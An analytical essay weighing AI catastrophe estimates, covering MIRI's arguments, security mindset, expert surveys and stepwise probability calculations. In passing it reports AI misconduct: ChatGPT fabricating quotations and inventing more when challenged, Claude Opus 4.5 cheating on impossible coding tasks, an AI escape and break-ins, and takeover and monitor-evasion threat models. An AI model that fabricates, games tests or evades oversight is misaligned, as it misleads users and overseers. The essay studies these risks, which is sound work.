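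Governments have been slower. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and Trump disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, as did Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. So the companies that would have to slow down were more willing to discuss it than the government, which could make them all slow down together. Amodei still rejects a full halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

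### Observations that fit both views

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough to keep AI under control and saw no point in more speculative work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his main reason, which is that developers can fail at alignment many times, survive, and learn from their mistakes. New models are expensive and improve gradually, so he doesn't expect any one to gain a decisive advantage.

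He has also argued that today's models mostly try to do what their developers want. He cites an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a lie detector and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He adds that models reason in writing, that they aren't yet clever enough to hide a plot in that reasoning, and that nobody has seen a model plotting to take over the world.

Other people see worse behaviour in the same models. One critic described asking ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document that it couldn't read. It invented some, and when he insisted on real ones, it invented more. Garriga-Alonso attributed this to unreliability. The critic thought it was closer to lying, because the inventions were just what a user would reward. Another commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when told to say if a task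 was impossible. This looks like a system that has learned to appear successful, as the pessimists would expect from training on ratings, rather than one that is plotting.

Barak's view has become more mixed since 2023. In Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), written before the summer's incidents, he says models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. He thinks AI has already passed the point where people can reliably supervise it themselves, but that alignment has kept improving because models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers can use some models to monitor others. He calls this perhaps the most important good news so far, and warns that if models did become schemers, it would be hard even to measure their alignment.

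Barak is much more pessimistic about how society will respond. He writes that it is not ready for AI and shows no sign of getting ready. In 2023 he expected disasters to teach people what to do. Now he doubts that governments would use even a pause well, because "it is hard to overestimate government's capability for inaction." Someone can therefore agree with Barak that failures will come early and still doubt that enough people will learn from them.

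Pessimists argue that none of these systems could have taken over if it had tried. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing team, agrees that the crucial problem, overseeing systems smarter than people, remains untested. Greenblatt expects many methods to start breaking down once models are far beyond human ability. All three work on partial measures, so they evidently don't think this makes the work hopeless.

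The good behaviour of weak systems is only slight evidence for the optimists' view. Suppose an optimist would have given a 95% chance that models as weak as today's would mostly behave well, and a pessimist 80%. Someone evenly split between the two views should move only to 54% in favour of the optimist after seeing that good behaviour. The break-ins are similarly weak evidence for the pessimists' view, since both sides could expect systems of this strength to cause some trouble that people survive.

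Other observations are harder to fit into both views. The pauses and delays count against the claim that companies would never give up time or money for safety. The escape in September and the doubled pace suggest that one embarrassing failure is not enough to bring the danger under control. If AI systems keep making useful progress on aligning stronger ones, as Claude Sonnet 5 did across a very small gap, the pessimists will have to say how large a gap would make the method fail.

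## Where the pessimists' confidence comes from

Experience so far fits both views, so it can't explain why some people are almost certain of catastrophe. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Yudkowsky puts the probability of an AI takeover above 98%. The critic agrees that the book gives valid reasons for concern, but thinks they are compatible with any probability from 10% to 90%.

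A figure as high as 98% requires great confidence in the reasoning behind it. Let m be the probability of catastrophe if the pessimists' picture of AI is right, b the probability if it is wrong, and c a person's confidence that it is right. The overall probability is

p = cm + (1 − c)b

Suppose m is 99% and b is 30%. To reach 95% overall, someone has to be 94% sure that the picture is right, and to reach 98%, they have to be nearly 99% sure. The pessimists therefore have to show that their picture is very likely to be right, which is much harder than showing that it is plausible.

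### Predicting the end without the path

Pessimists often defend their confidence by comparing AI to chess. Everybody knows that Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, will beat a human, even though nobody can predict its moves. They argue that we can likewise be sure a superintelligence would defeat humanity, even if we can't say how.

We can trust the chess forecast because players have ratings based on many past games. In the standard Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

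E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With an 800-point advantage, the stronger player should score 0.99. Chess players also follow the same rules and have opposite goals. A critic of MIRI asked how much of this applies to AI. It isn't obvious that humans and AI would be in a contest that only one side can win, or that all the humans would be on one side and all the AI systems on the other. The AI might not want to win, and "winning" could mean ending up with more resources than people have, without killing anyone.

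The chess comparison supports the pessimists' view that a superintelligence would probably succeed if it tried to defeat humanity, and Christiano largely agrees with them on this. But the comparison gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would try.

MIRI's defenders offered other examples. Chemists can often predict the final products of a reaction, but not the unstable compounds that form along the way. An atom with a half-life of one minute could decay at any moment, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 2^(−60), or less than one in a billion billion. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would be able to fly, because birds can, long before anyone had a working design.

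Endpoints can be easier to predict than paths. But scientists have measured the reactions and the half-lives, and nobody has made comparable measurements of superintelligence. Da Vinci's reasoning supports the claim that superintelligence is possible. The critic accepted this and agreed that superintelligence could be dangerous, objecting only to the conclusion that the probability of doom is therefore above 80%.

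### The demand for earlier predictions

The same critic complained that MIRI rarely makes novel predictions about events before doom, so nobody can check its theory in time. A commenter who agreed noted that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can usually say where telescopes will see it beforehand. Similarly, people who predicted how many infections COVID-19 would cause within five months also had a figure for two months.

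A defender of MIRI answered a critic by comparing doom to a collapse of the Gulf Stream. If scientists expect the current to collapse before 2095, most likely around 2050, they can be more confident about its state in 2100 than in 2040. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a date for doom, but the critic was asking what kind of evidence would make the pessimists think doom less likely. Scientists who can't predict when the current will collapse can still say which measurements would make them think a collapse less likely.

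Someone whose confidence has grown because of evidence should be able to say what evidence would have reduced it. If an observation is equally likely whether a theory is true or false, it shouldn't change anyone's confidence in the theory. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and he now puts it close to 100%. Suppose, to simplify, that a single event raised his estimate from 50% to 95%, and that he had given the event an even chance of happening. His original 50% had to be the average of what he would believe if the event happened and what he would believe if it didn't, so his estimate should have fallen to 5% if it hadn't happened.

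The pessimists do make some predictions. One is that alignment methods will stop working on much stronger systems, but people may not be able to test this safely. One commenter, who is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, expects developers to build a fairly safe AI that can do many office jobs before anyone builds a deadly one. Optimists expect this too, and the commenter doubted that being right would make people take the danger more seriously. A theory of doom might be true and still offer few early tests, but outsiders would then have less reason to share its supporters' confidence.

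### The narrow target

Another argument for pessimism is that an AI could have an enormous number of possible goals, and humans would survive under very few of them, so the AI will probably end up with one that kills us. Pessimists support this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so to judge which are likely, we also need to know how training selects among them. We could estimate the odds by counting possible goals if training chose one at random, but developers train AI on human writing and reward it for being helpful.

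The size of the target matters little. For example, commenters on *Success without dignity* discussed how long a guide to keeping humans alive would have to be for alien zookeepers. One suggested a single textbook, and another somewhere between kilobytes and megabytes. If the guide took one megabyte, or 8 million bits, the chance of producing it by flipping coins would be 2^(−8,000,000). But a computer can copy a megabyte almost instantly, and language models learn from far more text than that.

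The commenter who suggested the textbook thought the hard part would be getting an AI to care about human happiness, not teaching it what makes people happy. That is a serious worry, but it comes from the technical arguments about training, and counting goals adds little to it.

Karnofsky made a similar criticism in Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. He called the arguments based on the wide space of possible goals "kind of weak" and said people hadn't worked them out very well. He thinks nobody knows what goals an AI will learn from people's approval, and that both optimists and pessimists are overconfident. He finds it strange that so few people think the default approach could go fine but could also end in disaster.

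Some evidence suggests that training can produce the behavior developers intend. The critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book cites research in which models learned to follow instructions on narrow tasks, such as answering questions in English, and then also followed instructions about programming or in other languages. A commenter replied that Claude still cheats on one-hour programming tasks, and that people will find it much harder to notice cheating in alignment research. These observations suggest that the results of training are neither random nor fully reliable, but we can't infer from them how a system would behave if it could take over.

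The same commenter objected to the idea that not knowing the answer justifies middling odds. Someone who hasn't worked out the last digit of 139! (the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139) might give each digit a 10% chance. But the digit has to be 0, because one of the numbers being multiplied is 10. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky has found an argument about AI that is less clear than this but almost as hard to ignore once someone has understood it.

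This is a fair warning against treating every unfamiliar question as a coin flip. But anyone can check the argument about 139! in a few seconds, and nobody who does will disagree. Christiano has studied Yudkowsky's arguments closely and still disagrees with him. To justify being nearly certain, Yudkowsky has to explain why such a well-informed reader could get it wrong.

Even a misaligned AI that took over might not kill everyone. Karnofsky told Wiblin that such an AI might need only a tiny share of its resources to leave people a comfortable life on one planet, and that it might have some reason to do so. He said he had tried and failed to understand why people at MIRI are so sure that everyone would die.

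Another commenter on *Success without dignity* looked at how other species have fared under human domination. *Homo floresiensis*, a small relative of ours, is extinct, and farm animals may be worse off than if they had gone extinct. Humans nearly wiped out whales and gorillas before starting to protect them. Raccoons and rats have done fine by accident, and housecats live well. This is a low-quality way to estimate the odds, as the commenter acknowledged, but it shows a wide range of outcomes. That range is less reassuring about existential risk as a whole than about extinction, because an AI that kept humans like housecats would still have taken permanent control of the future.

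### What MIRI's failures show

MIRI spent years looking for a way to align a superintelligence and didn't find one. A newcomer to the online rationalist community, where many of MIRI's ideas developed, wrote that this failure didn't impress them without more details. They compared it with Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent, finite set of axioms can prove every mathematical truth. That proof showed mathematicians that a major research programme could not succeed, and they moved on. Nobody has a comparable proof that alignment is impossible or even extremely hard.

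A group's failure to solve alignment is some evidence that the problem is out of reach. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is out of reach for decades, and that if it isn't, a small group has a 20% chance of solving it in the time that MIRI has had. When one group fails, the chance that alignment is out of reach rises to only 56%. If ten groups fail after trying unrelated approaches, it rises to 90%. But if all ten use the same approach, and would therefore succeed or fail together, it rises only to 56%, the same as after one failure.

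MIRI's best-known technical work used mathematics to study idealised agents, and it isn't clear how much this reveals about the neural networks that companies now train. The failure of that work is stronger evidence against MIRI's approach than against the whole field. Soares also complains that hardly anyone works on the central problem. If he is right, we shouldn't conclude much from the fact that it remains unsolved.

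Anyone who treats failed research as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat successful research as evidence that it is easier. Pessimists answer that success with today's systems is weak evidence, because the methods will fail on stronger ones. They may be right, but in that case most of their confidence comes from the argument about stronger systems and very little from MIRI's record.

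### Security mindset

The security expert Bruce Schneier uses "security mindset" to mean a habit of thinking about how systems can be made to fail. Yudkowsky gives his own account of it in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue between Amber and Coral, the two characters who discussed the drone company.

Coral distinguishes security mindset from ordinary paranoia, in which a programmer imagines particular attacks and tries to block them. A paranoid programmer might encrypt the file of everyone's passwords and hide the key somewhere else. But the computer can still decrypt the file, so an attacker might trick it into doing so. Someone with security mindset would store only a "hash" of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a password but that is hard to turn back into one. An attacker who reads the file still can't log in.

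The hash is better because it removes an assumption. Coral says every belief that a system is secure depends on a story about why, and that the story should have as few assumptions as possible. Extra defences can help, but she wants at least one that is supposed to work by itself. If an amateur applies twenty weak codes in a row, an intern at a spy agency will break them in an afternoon, even though the amateur may think they can't all fail.

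Yudkowsky applies this to AI. When he said that developers should measure how fast an AI was improving while it ran overnight, somebody told him that it probably wouldn't improve fast enough to be dangerous. He answered that instead of guessing, developers should make the system suspend itself after a certain amount of improvement until a programmer approves, so that they would be safe however fast the system improved.

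Coral also explains why rare flaws matter. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive about 10^2400 different inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, a random input has about a 10^(−2300) chance of being one of them, so the program will effectively never misbehave by accident. But an intelligent attacker who understands the program may be able to find such an input. Pessimists expect a misaligned superintelligence to search for flaws in its developers' safety measures in the same way.

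All of this is good advice for engineers, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a system is to fail. Yudkowsky told developers to choose a design that would be safe at any speed so that they wouldn't need to estimate the speed. An engineer who designs a bridge to carry twice the expected load doesn't believe the load will be that heavy. Developers without a good argument that their AI is safe should refuse to run it whether its chance of killing everyone is 5% or 95%, so this rule doesn't help a forecaster work out which figure is closer to the truth.

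One claim in the dialogue could support a forecast. Coral says that people without security mindset always fail to secure a complex system, and that people who have it sometimes fail too. If alignment resembles computer security, and few AI developers have this mindset, we should expect them to fail. But computer systems fail so reliably because skilled people are trying to break into them. With a misaligned AI, the attacker would be the AI itself, and the two sides disagree about whether developers will build an AI that would try to attack.

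One campaigner for a global moratorium used security mindset to argue that doom is the default, claiming that failure on any one of four unsolved problems would be enough to cause it: choosing the right goals for an AI, getting it to adopt them, preventing misuse, and coordinating many developers. A critic replied that the campaigner had to show, for each problem, that failure would probably be catastrophic even if people solved the other three. The campaigner answered that nobody was close to solving any of them.

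That doesn't answer the critic, because an unsolved problem may still have only a moderate chance of causing a catastrophe. If each of the four problems independently had a 20% chance, the chance of at least one causing a catastrophe would be 59%. Each would need about a 44% chance for that figure to reach 90%.

### Small forces and strong forces

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force greater than zero as arbitrarily strong. For example, they assume any pressure for AI systems to pursue goals will very quickly make those systems as goal-directed as possible, and they call a regulation worthless if it can't stop every dangerous project. Grace offers this as a weak guess and says it may be very unfair.

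The campaigner for a moratorium gives Grace a good example by writing that doom flows "through the tiniest crack of imperfect alignment" once AI is superhuman. Critics who dismiss a delay of several months because it isn't permanent may be making the same mistake. Another sceptic applied Grace's remark to AI takeover stories. To kill people with an engineered virus, an AI would need materials, a sophisticated laboratory and a design that worked without much testing. People could defend themselves, hide, or cut off its electricity. The sceptic also thought some of these obstacles would affect many takeover plans, so an AI wouldn't necessarily succeed just by considering more of them.

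The pessimists can reply with Coral's example, in which a strong enough search turns a 10^(−2300) chance into a real danger. Grace's remark doesn't rule this out for AI. But Coral's attacker succeeds only if the flaw exists and he can find and use it before somebody fixes the program. Somebody who is nearly certain of doom needs to be confident that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to overcome each obstacle. Knowing that the obstacles are imperfect isn't enough to justify that confidence.

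### Luck and incompetent institutions

A commenter on Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* agreed with him that the burden of proof lies with the pessimists, but wasn't convinced by his default assumption that luck could be enough for humanity to survive. The commenter said people who introduce revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about the long-term consequences, and gave as examples social media companies, which made few efforts to prevent their products from changing society for the worse, and the food industry, which did little about obesity. Since people don't seem to be getting better at dealing with such problems, the commenter thought a good future would require a radical improvement in how humanity handles technology, and found it far-fetched that this could happen by luck.

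Many pessimists, including Soares, have even less trust in institutions. One participant in a discussion of alignment doubted that anybody could convince "our idiotic governments" of a complex technical fact that didn't suit them politically.

Distrust of companies and governments can make catastrophe seem much more likely to someone who thinks alignment is hard. But suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment is hard enough to require a competent response from these institutions, and that people will be fine without one if it is easier. Then the chance of catastrophe is only 60%, even if the institutions are certain to fail. To put the chance above 90%, a person has to be more than 90% sure that humanity needs competent institutions.

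Social media and obesity are also examples of harms that people survived and can still try to reduce. These examples suggest that companies and governments will manage AI badly, which Karnofsky expects too. To explain why bad management would be fatal this time, the pessimists need their argument about the first critical try. If they also assume that governments can't be trusted at all, they have to explain why those governments would negotiate and enforce a halt.

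The commenter who doubted Karnofsky's assumption thought that arguments about how hard alignment is and how fast AI is progressing mattered far more than general expectations. They also thought that probably no researcher knew enough about either question to be highly confident, and they didn't end up confident of doom themselves.

### Deference in a small community

People who can't judge the technical arguments often rely on those who seem able to. The newcomer who brought up Gödel had been in the rationalist community for a few months and was "quite freaked out" by the despair there. The newcomer wrote that when people smarter than you are scared, it seems wise to be concerned even if you don't fully understand why.

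In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky's estimates any more than to those of other smart people who have spent a lot of time on the subject. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky had probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, but pointed to Yudkowsky's record of dramatic and overconfident predictions. Garfinkel admitted that he had picked out the bad examples from that record.

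Garfinkel was especially concerned about newcomers, who may not realise how much the experts disagree. He also worried about deference cascades, in which people adopt a view from others who got it second-hand. He thought exaggerated estimates could make people anxious, lead them to neglect other risks, and give the community a reputation for being irrational or cultish.

Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate of doom and decides that each pessimistic expert should triple the odds. After hearing from ten experts, they should raise their estimate to 99.98% if the experts reached their views independently, but only to 25% if nine of them copied the tenth. A newcomer who meets ten worried people can't easily tell whether those people formed their views independently.

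Some of Garfinkel's readers objected that people defer for different reasons. One suggested correcting Yudkowsky's views for overconfidence but still giving them a lot of weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is right 45% of the time when he says he is 90% sure of something surprising. He would score worse on accuracy than someone who answered 50% every time. But if most other people gave his ideas only a 5% chance, someone choosing which research to fund would gain a lot by listening to him. This is a good reason to take his ideas seriously, but it also requires lowering the probabilities he assigns to them.

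Another reader, imagining they had no expertise, was inclined to give Yudkowsky's views significant weight without any correction. Garfinkel later wrote in the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

A community can also mislead its members by looking mainly for arguments on one side. One sceptic pointed out that no group has worked as hard to find reasons to relax about AI as this community has to find reasons to worry. A defender of the pessimists replied that this matters less now that the field is older, because people who have already found a thousand arguments are unlikely to have missed a decisive one, and anybody can read the arguments and judge them.

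The sceptic also noticed that people often become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, and suspected social pressure. The defender thought that people everywhere else face stronger pressure not to worry, because the danger sounds like science fiction. People in the Bay Area encounter both better arguments and more social pressure to worry, so we can't tell which of these changed their minds.

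### Psychological explanations

Some people explain their opponents' estimates by their motives. Karnofsky describes a common view that humanity is doomed without a miracle, so nothing matters except buying time and finding brilliant people with unexpected ideas. He suspects that this view suits people who like pure research and would rather not think about public relations, reputations and regulators. He says he normally dislikes making such accusations, but he finds it strange, for almost any goal, to assume that only revolutionary research matters, especially when time is short.

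MIRI's leaders have since moved towards policy and communications, the work that Karnofsky suspected such people of avoiding. His suspicion may still be true of some individuals, but it can't explain why MIRI remains so pessimistic.

The pessimists make the opposite accusation. The campaigner for a moratorium thought that people who put the chance of doom at 10% or less don't understand alignment, are thinking wishfully, or want to sound respectable. One person who gives about 5% offers some support for the last explanation. They described reading the pessimists' arguments, finding them fairly persuasive, and then lowering their estimate because of worries about the pessimists' community. Somebody replied that many people seem to use 5% to mean "can't rule it out", and asked why not 0.1%.

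But it is reasonable to discount a source that you think exaggerates, even if doing so also gives you an estimate that seems moderate. If people were lowering their estimates to seem moderate, we would expect them to give higher figures anonymously than under their own names, which a survey could test. Wishful thinking is harder to test. Karnofsky has an obvious interest in believing that careful AI companies can succeed, and in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* he accepts that his wife's position at Anthropic might affect his views. But he also says he isn't emotionally attached to his outlook and would enjoy working under the pessimists' assumptions at least as much.

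The campaigner offered up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that the chance of doom, given AGI, is 10% or less. A critic called this an isolated demand for rigour, because nobody has a detailed technical argument for a figure above 10% either. The campaigner's own figure was about 90%, and nearly all of the remaining 10% came from exotic possibilities, such as our living in a simulation. That leaves almost no chance that alignment is easier than expected or that people solve it in time. Someone who demands a technical argument for a 10% chance of doom should be able to give one for considering both of these outcomes so unlikely.

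### Turner and Shapira

In August 2026, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had just resigned from Google DeepMind, debated these questions with Liron Shapira, a podcast host who calls himself a Yudkowskian. Turner discovered the rationalist community in 2016, when he searched for the best Harry Potter fan fiction and found a novel by Yudkowsky. He became one of the most highly rated users of LessWrong, the community's main website. At the end of 2021, he still shared most of Yudkowsky's worldview and put the chance of doom at 80–85% if somebody developed AGI.

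Turner began to change his mind in early 2022, when he met Quintin Pope, a researcher at his university who thought the usual arguments that alignment is difficult contained real confusions. He now says that technical alignment has gone "pretty awesome, super awesome", and that Yudkowsky was wrong on some points and hasn't acknowledged it. Shapira remains much less optimistic.

Turner's story shows how much a person's estimate can depend on whom they happen to meet. But it doesn't show that he was wrong in 2021 or is right now, since a chance meeting influenced him both times. Growing too comfortable at an AI company would be a poor explanation for his change of mind, because it happened before he joined Google DeepMind, and he later quit over the company's contract with the American military, which he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

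Turner also doesn't sound like someone who wants to reassure people. He thinks companies are developing AI too quickly, though he wouldn't endorse the Pause AI movement. Shapira suggested that Turner accepts that a superintelligence could kill everybody but expects developers to build it safely. Turner corrected only the last part, saying that he expects them to produce a safe result but "wouldn't call what we're doing safe development."

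## What forecasts, surveys and past predictions say about that confidence

Turner and Shapira both know the technical arguments well and still disagree about how likely doom is. Others in the field disagree as widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports estimates ranging from effectively zero to 99.9%, the figure given by computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, and the rest comes from people answering different questions.

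### What each number refers to

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several recent estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without giving a time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it."

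The philosopher Will MacAskill has put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 3%. In his response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he called the risk high but not extremely high, for example 1% to 40%. Katja Grace has estimated a 7% chance that AI destroys the world.

| Who | Estimate | Event | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Over 90% | Human extinction | None stated | No aggressive policy response soon |
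| Alex Turner, in late 2021 | 80–85% | "Doom" | None stated | Somebody develops AGI |
| Marcus Williams | 70% (reported) | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% | No humans left | Ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | None stated |
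| Geoffrey Hinton | About 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Katja Grace | 7% | AI destroys the world | None stated | None stated |
| Will MacAskill | About 3%, later 1–40% | Takeover by misaligned AI | None stated | None stated |

Soares, Hubinger and Hinton are talking about the same event over the same ten years, so they really do disagree. Most of the other rows are hard to compare. A 10% risk in every decade would add up to 52% over seventy years, though nobody in the table claims the risk stays constant. Summaries can also misstate the time span. The one at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's figure as the chance of extinction "this decade", which has about four years left. The article itself correctly says within the next decade.

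The conditions attached to an estimate matter just as much. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 90% without a global halt and 10% with one, and think a halt is 75% likely. Their overall estimate would be 30%, even though they agree with MIRI about what happens without a halt.

The same percentage can also describe very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports Hinton's 10% alongside a 10% estimate from more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The experts estimated the chance that, if nobody adds more safeguards, AI will within five years cause over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, an amount of damage that a single severe hurricane can do.

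### The newest survey of AI researchers

A survey at least lets researchers ask everyone the same question. The research group AI Impacts has run a large survey of AI researchers four times since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, well before the break-ins and pauses of 2026. It invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and analysed 1,580 responses.

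The main question on extreme risk was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which leaves non-experts with no consensus to follow. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, since both are far too high.

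These answers don't support near-certainty in either direction. They also can't refute the pessimists, because researchers can publish at a machine-learning conference without having studied alignment.

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied. If the rest would have given an average of 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 6% instead of 18%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method, and in the 2023 round the organisers found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That makes bias from differences in career or region less likely, but worried people within each group could still have been more likely to reply. The average could also be too low. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

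The researchers' forecasts of progress are a reason to treat all their numbers with care. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they said 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is strange, and AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large. The answers about extinction seem steadier. AI Impacts asked that question in three versions, and the average across them was 18.2%, almost the same as for the main version.

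Forecasters also have a reputation for placing human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this pattern "moving horizon" bias, though the evidence for it comes from a small set of predictions. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit the pattern well, because the expected time until human-level AI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years by the end of 2024.

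### Who answers, and how to average them

Who is surveyed can change the result more than any improvement in the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event nearly the same question as AI Impacts. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with a median of 5% among researchers in 2023. People who attend an event about existential risk are presumably more worried than most, but the two surveys also took place more than two years apart, and the Harvard version added a phrase about AI development being "unimpeded".

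Agreement can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their answers centred on 10%, the same as the median researcher's, but they probably reflect published surveys and the choices developers made in training. The models' agreement therefore adds little to the survey their answers may have come from.

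Experts still disagree when the question specifies an outcome and a deadline. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put it at 60–80%, while others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak. A third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

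When people disagree this much, the result also depends on how their forecasts are averaged. If four forecasters answer 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 90%, their mean is 25%, mostly because of the last answer, while averaging their log-odds gives about 5%. Both methods are standard, and a journalist could report either figure as what the experts think.

### Multiplying the steps

Other people reach a number by breaking the path to catastrophe into steps. One reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book estimated the chance of each step, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

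- There is a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent AI agents.
- There is a 30% chance that roughly the current training methods fail to prevent catastrophic misalignment.
- There is a 30% chance that more sophisticated alignment methods fail too.
- There is a 40% chance that people don't shut the technology down after near misses.
- There is an 80% chance that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone.

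The product is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

A more worried person might choose 95%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 95%. None of those numbers seems extreme, but their product is 23%, almost nine times the reviewer's 2.6%. His estimate covers only misaligned AI, while the AI Impacts question also covers people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. He puts the chance of that at about 8%, which brings his total to roughly 10%, close to the median researcher's answer.

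Yudkowsky, like Soares, calls this way of arguing the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be higher than 50%. Yudkowsky thinks people rarely adjust enough for this. He also thinks they avoid giving any stage a probability close to 100%, and overlook routes to the same outcome that skip some of the stages.

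The reviewer says that his probabilities are conditional, which is the right answer in principle but hard to carry out. He gives better alignment methods the same 30% chance of failing as the default ones, even though the default ones failing would suggest that alignment is hard. Suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is hard, in which case each method has a 90% chance of failing, and that otherwise each has a 10% chance. The default methods then have a 30% chance of failing, as he assumes, but if they fail, the better methods have a 70% chance of failing too. That change alone raises his total from 2.6% to 6%.

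Another critic of such calculations pointed out that you can get almost any result by splitting a claim differently. Someone might give a 50% chance that developers fail to align a superintelligence. If asked separately whether known methods, new methods, and help from AI systems will fail, the same person might say 60% each time, which multiplies to 22%.

Refusing to break the claim down has a drawback too, because it hides the assumptions. Anyone who puts the chance of doom at 95% and accepts these five steps as the only route has to give them an average probability of about 99%. They may have good reasons, but they should be able to explain, for instance, why people are almost certain not to stop after a near miss. The reviewer broke his estimate into steps, so critics can see exactly which ones to dispute, which they can't do with a single figure, whether it is 95% or 0.1%.

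### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They ask how humanity could survive, and find four main ways:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would get it there.
- In alignment, extremely powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
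- In oversight, some of these systems have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues think this puts the burden of proof on the optimists, who have to say which story they believe and defend it. A technical plateau has to happen despite the money and talent going into AI. It also has to prevent more than superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and the economy might be dangerous enough to destroy humanity. A ban has to hold even though every country would gain by breaking it. Alignment has to work despite conflicts over resources and over people's attempts to control the AI. Oversight needs safety measures that become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, but there are limits to how reliable people can make them.

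The two approaches use the same arithmetic. The reviewer's five steps also list ways to survive, all of which must fail for destruction to happen, and he sounds optimistic only because he thinks several of them are likely to work. If each of the four stories had a 50% chance of working after the previous ones failed, the chance of destruction would be 6%. For that chance to fall below 1%, each story would need about a 68% chance of working, and for it to rise above 90%, each could have only about a 3% chance. This method therefore makes the risk hard to dismiss, but it also makes near-certainty of doom hard to justify unless one cause defeats all four stories.

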